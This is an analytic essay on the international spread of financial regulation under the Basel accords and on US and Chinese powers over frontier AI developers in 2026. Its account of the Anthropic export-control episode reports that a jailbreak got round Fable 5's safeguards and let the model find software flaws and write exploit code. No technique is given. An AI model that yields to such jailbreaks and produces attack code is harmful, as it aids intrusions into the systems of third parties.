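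Accounting rules spread with far less pressure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required foreign companies listed in New York to present their accounts under American rules. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz did so, a 1993 profit of 615 million marks under German rules became a loss of 1.8 billion. Companies accepted such results because they wanted access to American investors, and several European firms voluntarily adopted American or similar international rules. Poor accounting abroad did little harm to the United States, so Washington put little effort into the international accounting committee, but the committee's rules still ended up close to American ones.

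Information sharing fits the model worst. Regulators investigating fraud often need trading records from abroad, but foreign regulators have little to gain by handing over their own firms' secrets, so the model predicts that few would agree to it. But American regulators had signed more than 90 bilateral agreements by the end of 1997, and British regulators had signed 45. Simmons concedes that she probably underestimated the harm that fraud abroad did to the United States, and adds that bilateral deals were an easy way to deal with it. After the British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 with large positions hidden across two Asian exchanges, regulators began to treat information sharing as a way to protect the whole financial system. In 1996, 49 exchanges and clearing houses and 14 regulators signed broader agreements.

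The model explains a lot with two variables, but these cases are a weak test of it because Simmons chose them to illustrate the four combinations. They cannot show how often the predictions hold across financial rules in general. She also admits that it is hard to specify in advance how much harm an externality will do. This makes it possible to infer the harm afterwards from the fact that the centre acted, which is roughly what happened with information sharing.

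### Rival explanations of the accord

Simmons takes the American rule as given and asks how it spread. Other scholars have asked why the Fed wanted an international rule, and they mostly attribute it to American politics.

Prabhakar argues that the Fed was fighting a turf war. In the mid-1980s Vice President George H.W. Bush proposed taking away most of the Fed's powers over banks, with support from the FDIC and the OCC. Both agencies were also resisting the Fed's plan for risk weights. An international accord would force them to choose between accepting the Fed's approach and damaging American credibility abroad. Because the Fed supervised holding companies, a rule for those companies would also affect their banks, including ones the other agencies supervised. The Bank of England had similar worries, because the finance minister, Nigel Lawson, was considering moving bank supervision elsewhere.

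The Fed clearly had this motive, but the thesis itself contains reasons to doubt that it was the main one. Congress had told the Fed in 1983 to press foreign governments on capital, so Volcker had reason to take the subject to Basel even without a rivalry. The OCC had also had a seat on the Basel Committee since 1978 and the FDIC since 1984, so the Fed could lead the negotiations but could not exclude its rivals.

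Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, focus on politicians rather than agencies. They argue that politicians sometimes propose international institutions to escape a dilemma at home, and that these institutions can be designed to move wealth from one country to another. In the American case, Congress wanted banks to hold more capital after the debt crisis, but a stricter rule for American banks alone would have helped their Japanese competitors. A common rule would put some of the cost on Japanese banks. On this account, the other countries agreed only after the United States had used its financial market power to remove the option of keeping the status quo.

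This account describes the same pressure as Simmons does, but more harshly, and for the G-10 it seems at least as accurate as an explanation based on market incentives. The claim about Japan is weaker. Prabhakar points out that the Fed readily let Japanese banks count some of their unrealised gains as capital, and that they could raise new equity more cheaply than American banks, so complying would cost them less each year. Japan's finance ministry also wanted stricter rules and used foreign pressure to overcome its own banks' opposition. The accord was poorly suited to weakening Japanese competitors, though American politicians may well have hoped it would do so.

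The political scientist David Singer, whose 2007 study Prabhakar discusses, argues that regulators have to balance the stability of their banks against their competitiveness. Thin capital called for a stricter rule, but a country that imposed one alone would have put its banks at a disadvantage against Japanese competitors. An international rule could make banks more stable without making them less competitive. The timing fits this account well, since American capital ratios had been falling while Japanese banks grew. Prabhakar argues instead that regulators wanted to strengthen their position at home and spoke of stability and competitiveness to justify it. Fed officials did tell Congress about Japanese competition, but they would have done so under either theory, so their public statements can't settle the question.

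These accounts explain the deal between Washington and London better than Simmons does, because her model treats the dominant centre as a single actor that has already chosen its rule, and in 1987 the United States had not chosen one. Her description of later negotiations as "merely splitting hairs" is also hard to reconcile with what Germany won. Prabhakar's explanation, that consensus voting gives the most reluctant member a strong bargaining position, better accounts for the content of the accord, which Simmons did not set out to explain. But her account of reputation and market pressure is still the most convincing explanation of why dozens of countries with no seat in Basel later copied the rule, a question the rival accounts barely address.

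### When the United States hesitated

American regulators have also delayed Basel rules that the United States helped to write. The Fed led the talks on Basel II, the committee's 2004 revision, but the FDIC and OCC resisted it at home. The United States had still not implemented it when the financial crisis began in 2007. The committee wrote Basel III after the crisis, and its members were supposed to apply the final parts from January 2023.

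American regulators published a proposal for those final parts only in 2023, and it was so controversial that they started again. In March 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC replaced it with three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). These would reduce the capital burden on banks (Koyluoglu, 2026, *Looser Basel capital rules don't mean a windfall for bank shareholders*). They had no implementation date, which made it harder for banks' risk teams to get the money to prepare, according to *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026).

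Britain and the EU had meanwhile been waiting to see what the United States would do. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, postponed the British version of the package by a year, to January 2027, and said it wanted more clarity about American plans. The EU applied most of the package from January 2025 but postponed the rules on trading to 2026 and then to 2027, citing the need for fair competition with banks elsewhere.

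Those trading rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), set how much capital a bank needs against losses on the bonds, shares and derivatives it trades. A bank can calculate the amount with a standard formula or, if its regulator approves, with its own internal models. The models must pass demanding tests, and many banks have decided the models are not worth the effort. The American proposal would make them somewhat more attractive.

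Regulators elsewhere spent much of 2026 adjusting to it. In April the PRA was reviewing the American and EU proposals before finishing its own rules on models, and David Bailey of the Bank of England expected a global consensus (Devasabai, 2026, *BoE’s Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*). In May the European Commission planned permanent changes to keep a level playing field with the United States (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). Temporary relief followed in June, but Bautzer (2026) found in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that it had done little to encourage European banks to use their own models.

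The American approach was hard to copy. In *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves*, Wilkes (2026) reported that, according to experts, many minor differences in the American rules together created a stronger incentive to use models. By November, risk managers expected a reform inspired by the American one to increase model use only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

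The American rules were still not final on 1 December 2026, when EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Fed was preparing to complete them. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said completing them would make it easier for banks to plan.

Some banks were already working under the trading rules. According to Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, Bank of Montreal and the Swiss bank UBS had both chosen the standard formula. Both thought regulators could still follow the softer American version.

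Simmons's model fits much of this, because it covers deregulation by the dominant centre as well as new restrictions. Her explanation for the spread of the 1988 accord, that strict rules improve a bank's reputation, fits less well, because London and Brussels were reluctant to go ahead of New York. She did recognise that beyond some level, extra capital costs a bank more than looking safer is worth. British and EU regulators acted as though their banks had reached that level. They seem to have expected little benefit from having stricter trading rules than New York, and worried about losing business to American banks.

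## What can the United States make its AI developers do?

The US government can force an American developer to withdraw a model within hours, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. But no general law lets it order a developer to test or repair a model, so it has relied on requests backed by the threat of export controls. The standing legal duties for frontier developers come from the states, mainly California and New York, and the Trump administration wants to override some state AI laws.

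### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June, deals with one danger from frontier models, that they can help people break into computer systems. It does not cover other dangers, such as biological weapons or models that escape human control. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up two things.

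Under the federal order, officials use classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities to set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying agency, decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". A developer therefore has to ask the government whether its model counts, whereas California's law sets its threshold in computing operations, which a developer can count for itself.

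The other was a voluntary framework for cooperation. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building crosses the threshold. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. The partners are meant to use the model to protect critical infrastructure before attackers get anything similar. So the 30 days come before the first limited release, and the public may wait longer.

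The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, and Trump could hardly have imposed it by executive order alone. The law and policy site Just Security pointed out that mandatory licensing would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new act of Congress. Two law firms still expected the order to matter. Ropes & Gray (2026) noted how extensive a structure it set up for a voluntary scheme, and Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), warned developers that taking part might become an industry norm.

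### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter took effect immediately and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models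 down for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government had acted on a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 found several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, from its cheapest line.

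On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. The restriction on Fable 5 remained, so the public still had neither model.

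OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day. It had planned an open launch but released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and said the government had asked for it. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad release.

Lutnick ended the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. The letter ending the controls, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models or release them to foreigners. DW, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed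 to look for security risks proactively, deal with them and cooperate with the government. Lutnick wrote on X of two weeks' work to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic's own statement is more specific. It promised:

- early access for government evaluators to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models, with Anthropic staff on hand to help
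- quick notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and a look at its threat reports before publication
- dedicated teams and computing power for joint research
- work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the technique described in the Amazon report. It blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

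The government
had formally denied the model only to foreigners, but Americans lost it too, and everyone who uses Fable 5 now gets a version with a filter that Anthropic developed while negotiating with the government. The export control had the effect of a domestic safety order because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A developer that could do so would keep its American customers and could resist the government for longer.

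### Is using a model an export?

The June letter was an is-informed letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, with no public notice or comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The June letter was unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

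Commerce cited two legal grounds. The first, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a separate regulation, lets the bureau require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries, including China and Russia. The regulation fits the case badly, as the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, because the letter applied to Canadians as much as to Russians and identified no military-intelligence use.

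Commerce also made two new legal claims. The first was that an AI model is itself a controlled technology. The nearest precedent was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to control the export of some model weights (the trained parameters). The Trump administration had declined to enforce that rule.

The second claim was broader. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described it as a shift from controlling transfers of technology to controlling mere use. If someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a piece of code, for example, the request goes to a server, where the model runs and returns an answer without its weights ever leaving the server.

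Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But the technology must be released, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote access, evidently because members thought the bureau lacked that power.

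One possible reply from Commerce is that access to a model can leak what it has learned, which makes giving access a little like handing over the technology. In distillation, for example, a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek of this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the original source code.

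A better reply is that some of a model's answers may be controlled technology, if they contain the information needed to build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds this arguable. But Lutnick's letter controlled the whole model, including its help with recipes and tax returns. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

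Legion LegalTech, an American Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argues that the order exceeds what the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes allow. Legion also argues that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, by which time it had got what it wanted from Anthropic without having to win in court.

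Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but complied the same evening, even though the legal case for it was weak. The company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing earlier that month, and a company in that position can't easily spend a year fighting the government over its newest product.

### Britain and the EU ask for exemptions

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this did not protect British access. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the letter asking the White House for an exemption, and a source said there was "zero chance" of getting one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials expected any relaxation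 to apply globally.

Ten days after the shutdown, Chandler (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* that the EU was also lobbying the White House for an exemption. These accounts of private talks rely partly on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with the exemptions of 26 June, which went to American organisations. A British power company could not use Mythos 5, although a British engineer at an approved American power company could.

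Britain and the EU regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, when everyone else did, on terms Anthropic had settled with Washington. Anthropic was still talking to US officials about Mythos 5 for Glasswing's foreign partners. Chandler took the episode as evidence that Britain and Europe need their own AI infrastructure. The episode may also have made them warier of relying on American rules.

### Security measure or political leverage?

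David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has given the fullest version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks says that a partner trusted by both sides showed officials the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks also said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable and that the government used the export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

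Others suspected punishment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, traces the quarrel to a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic went to court. When the June letter arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that each passing day proved the Pentagon was right to throw Anthropic out.

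The scope of the order is hard to explain on security grounds. It shut out British and Canadian users over a flaw that, according to Anthropic's tests, only gave attackers what they could already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check. The government reportedly planned no similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities. Dean Ball, who worked briefly in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme hawkishness, and noted that the same administration favoured exporting advanced chips to China.

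Other facts also weigh against the punishment theory. Two weeks after the letter, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, although it had no comparable feud with OpenAI. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 once Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak and promised closer cooperation. None of the published terms mentions autonomous weapons, surveillance or the Pentagon contract. If officials wanted concessions on those issues, they gave up their strongest leverage without getting any, at least in public. Anthropic had also said that the original Mythos was too dangerous for broad release, so officials did not have to invent the idea that this family of models could be a weapon.

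Most plausibly, a real security concern prompted the order and hostility to Anthropic made it harsher. If Anthropic did refuse an earlier request, as Sacks claims, there is an innocent explanation for why it was treated differently from OpenAI, which agreed when asked. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statement of 12 June, which describes only verbal evidence from the government.

In a weaker sense, though, the order clearly was leverage. The government got promises of early access, staff and computing power from Anthropic, far more than a fix for one jailbreak. Some of this continued nearly two years of voluntary testing, and Anthropic might have offered the rest anyway, but it announced the promises on the day it got its product back.

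### An unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the start of August. The White House would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

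The government also now publishes less about its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates models, used to publish some of its reviews. Officials told it to stop while they put the June order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*.

Outsiders therefore do not know whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment to Axios, and Britain did not reply. Conner raises the more serious possibility that the framework might stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. The June order contains no such ban, but it gives the government a role in choosing who sees a covered model early. If officials used that role to exclude Britain's AI Security Institute, Britain would lose the chance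 to test American models before release, a chance it had with Fable 5.

Several critics argue that the framework is in effect a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made this argument on 26 June, citing the loss of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, develops it.

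Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system. But the government now sets the standard a model must meet, helps decide who gets early access and, in OpenAI's case, decided when the public could use the model. OpenAI's agreement was formally voluntary, but the company had just seen Anthropic lose its best model for two weeks. Conner worries that a president could use this power to hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or secretly demand changes to a model's answers. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also objects to the secrecy, arguing that outsiders can't learn anything from a test whose criteria they never see.

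"Licensing" describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June fairly well, but it is less accurate for the framework as a whole. Under a real licensing system, applicants can read the criteria and appeal a refusal, and operating without a licence is illegal. Under the June order, a developer may release a model without asking anyone. To stop a release, the government would need some other authority, probably the same disputed theory of exports. The arrangement holds as long as no large developer is willing to test that theory.

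It is also unpredictable. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's interventions in individual companies a "shadow AI policy" because they shape the industry without stated rules. Foreign legislators who wanted to adopt the framework would have no text to copy.

Neither Anthropic nor Conner objects to the government having the power to block a dangerous model. Anthropic wants a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions that the government must disclose and courts can review.

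### The November rule on rented chips

In November the government again acted on remote access, this time to chips. A Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them from a data centre in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to prevent this.

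The rule took effect on 19 November. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers data centres that serve customers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that export regulators use. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them in a single data centre or a group of linked ones.

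Sellers also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has an American headquarters or parent. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

The rule has a firmer legal basis than the June letter because it requires a licence for the chip itself, which plainly falls under export law, and treats remote access as the chip's end use. So Commerce doesn't have to argue that renting a chip is an export. Its position is weaker on data centres that already have their chips, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about them contestable.

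The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export classification that specifically controlled model weights. The repeal came five months after the administration claimed power over the mere use of a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security can still send another is-informed letter, but developers have no published threshold for predicting when it might do so.

The bureau may have little say in the matter. It announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had written the November rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said this was the first rule they had seen the bureau issue that it had not written itself (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

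None of this regulates how an American developer tests or releases a model. The burden falls on chip suppliers, data-centre operators abroad and the Chinese companies that rent from them. The government made access to the chips conditional on the customer's nationality, though it could have required safety tests instead.

### California, New York and pre-emption

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California. The state's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) places planning and reporting duties on large frontier developers and protects employees who raise safety concerns. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

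New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to match California's law more closely. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

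New York is mainly a host to these companies. It has assigned their oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises foreign banks' branches in the state. The department has long experience regulating firms from elsewhere that want to do business in New York, but little experience judging AI models.

California's rules are public, apply equally to every large developer and cover dangers beyond hacking, but they do not give the state power to hold back a model it thinks is unsafe. The federal government, by contrast, has shown that it can take a model off the market, but it has not published a standard for when it will do so.

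The Trump administration has tried to limit what states can do. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department has since intervened in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to Pillsbury (2026). That law has little to do with frontier models, but a ruling against it could encourage challenges to SB 53.

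An executive order cannot cancel a state law. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress that overrides (pre-empts) the law. Congress has been reluctant to pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In June 2026 a bipartisan group circulated a discussion draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily pre-empt certain state laws, but it has no legal force.

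Trump's December order quickly met opposition. Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to deny it federal funds, and Axios' *AI+ Government* found that state lawmakers in both parties had no plans to stop passing AI laws. If Congress pre-empted those laws without setting its own requirements for developers, the United States could still switch off a developer's model but would no longer have public rules for testing models.

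## What can China make its AI developers do?

China can keep a model from its own public until the developer has registered it. The rules that apply before launch mainly control which topics a model's output can cover. China could also almost certainly stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, which no government can take back once they are public. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on AI, but they would leave open-weight releases almost unrestricted.

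### Registration and training data

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued its main rules on generative AI in 2023. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) explains that any model a company offers to the public must reflect "core socialist values" and appear in a public registry of algorithms before launch. American developers do not need such a listing to launch a model at home.

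A technical standard called TC260-003 details how developers should filter training data and score a model's answers, and how the model should respond to sensitive questions. To check a source of training data, the developer samples 4,000 items from it. If more than 5 percent contain "illegal and negative" information, the developer must blacklist the source.

A random sample of that size will usually come within about 0.7 percentage points of the true share. But the limit applies to the share of prohibited material in a source, whatever the total amount. A source with ten million documents, 4 percent of them prohibited, would almost certainly pass, and the developer's other filters would have to catch the 400,000 prohibited documents.

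Developers must also suspend service to users who repeatedly try to get prohibited answers from a model. Other standards require labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both where users can see them and in the file's metadata.

### How much of this is about safety?

Some of these duties would look familiar to a Western regulator. Labels help people recognise fake videos, and suspending a user can stop someone from getting help with a cyberattack. Wong and Fedasiuk accept that Beijing and Washington share some aims, such as keeping AI away from would-be bioterrorists and cybercriminals.

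The requirement to reflect "core socialist values" is plainly political. The data test is at least partly political, because in practice it keeps out information that the Communist Party finds inconvenient. The suspension rule can serve political or security purposes, since it could apply to someone who keeps asking about the killings in Beijing on 4 June 1989 or to a hacker. The registry is also useful for both purposes because it records who is offering what.

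Official guidance on AI safety covers political control as well as public safety. A think tank under the industry ministry published an AI safety benchmark that tests models on "sensitive politics", including territorial claims and historical issues. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, treats threats to "ideological safety" as a risk alongside threats to public safety. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security, so an English translation can make a rule about political security sound like one about accidents.

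Wong and Fedasiuk, who work at the American Enterprise Institute and want Washington to compete harder over AI rules, conclude that China has so far put the security of the regime first. That seems right for the binding rules, since none of the duties above requires a developer to find out whether a model can help design a weapon or evade human control. This may change, as President Xi Jinping called for better safeguards against "loss of control" in a speech in July 2026. For now, the Chinese state has more power than California to hold back a model, but it uses that power mostly for purposes other than preventing these dangers.

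### From private meetings to a draft export rule

In 2026 Beijing also began trying to keep AI technology and the companies that own it from moving abroad. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). New rules in June tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. Officials were investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had left China had broken export law.

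Over the same weeks, the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Z.ai, a start-up also known as Zhipu. Three unnamed people told Reuters that the talks covered limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two of them said the talks included open models. Officials also raised the idea of making leaks or theft of AI technology a national security offence. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* adds that the ministry discussed limiting transfers of key training data.

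Chinese legal experts had already suggested a graded system at a roundtable in May. Developers would only need to file a notice for basic open-source tools, but would undergo a security review for more advanced ones. The state would bar public release of the most sensitive frontier models or restrict them to domestic use.

On 16 October, the ministries of commerce and science published a much milder proposal. It would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that China bans or restricts from export, as part of a revision covering 40 technologies. A ban is absolute, but a company can export restricted technology if it gets permission, according to the translators' note in MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

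The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists further export bans on the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The draft would restrict exports of tools that help find software vulnerabilities.

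It is unclear how the restriction on vulnerability tools applies to general-purpose models. Kimi K2.7, a general-purpose Chinese model, matched Fable 5 on the hacking tasks that Anthropic reran. The restriction could cover most good Chinese models if ordinary coding skill counts as a vulnerability tool, but it misses much of the danger if only specialised tools count.

The draft also sets thresholds for large models, according to a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) lists them as more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten. California's law uses the same number of operations. The top-ten test would cover an efficient model that stayed under the other two limits, but someone would have to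 maintain the ranking, which could change with every major release.

Most ways foreigners use Chinese models would stay outside the controls or get a licence almost automatically. The middle column of this table relies on the commerce ministry's explanation, carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The last column follows from who holds the model.

| How a foreign customer gets a restricted model | Treatment under the draft | Can Beijing change or withdraw the model later? |
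|---|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or an API | No export licence needed | Yes, by ordering the developer to do it |
| On an overseas cloud that the developer owns | Automatic licence possible | Yes, while the developer controls the servers |
| On the customer's own servers | Export licence needed | Only if the customer depends on the developer for updates or support |
| As published weights | Automatic licence | No |

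The draft therefore treats publishing a model, the form of release Beijing can control least, more leniently than selling it privately. A foreign bank that wants a restricted model on its own servers would need a licence, but if the developer publishes the same model, the bank can download it for free. The draft also differs sharply from Washington's June letter to Anthropic, which treated the mere use of a model as an export.

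Commercial interest probably explains the leniency. Industry participants warned regulators that tighter controls would limit international adoption, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The ministry says it took the views of major companies into account. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT 2026) explains that Chinese developers publish weights to gain users, and then hope to sell them cloud and support services. Webster adds that open models attract investors and staff, and that a developer short of chips can let others supply the computing power.

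### What is in force?

The new export controls are still a proposal. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the public could comment until 15 November. By early December the ministries had not announced a final catalogue. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reports that the previous revision went from a draft on 2 January 2025 to a final text on 15 July. At that pace, the AI controls would be finalized around the end of April 2027.

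But a temporary duty to register has applied since 16 October and will last until the final catalogue takes effect. A company must decide for itself whether its technology is on the draft list. If so, it has to register before transferring ownership abroad, licensing the technology for use abroad or coming under foreign control. The duty also covers exports that a company had begun but not finished by 16 October.

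On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to Reuters. Foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, so the announcement did not open a new market.

The wording is odd because the ministry describes registration as a way to learn about exports and guard against risks, not as a permit. Either officials already treat it as a permit or the account is exaggerated. The difference may be small in practice, since few Chinese developers would publish a major model after the ministry had questioned their registration.

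Webster has little doubt that the government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". The releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 therefore suggest that officials did not consider the risks unacceptable. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download within a week of the October proposal, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

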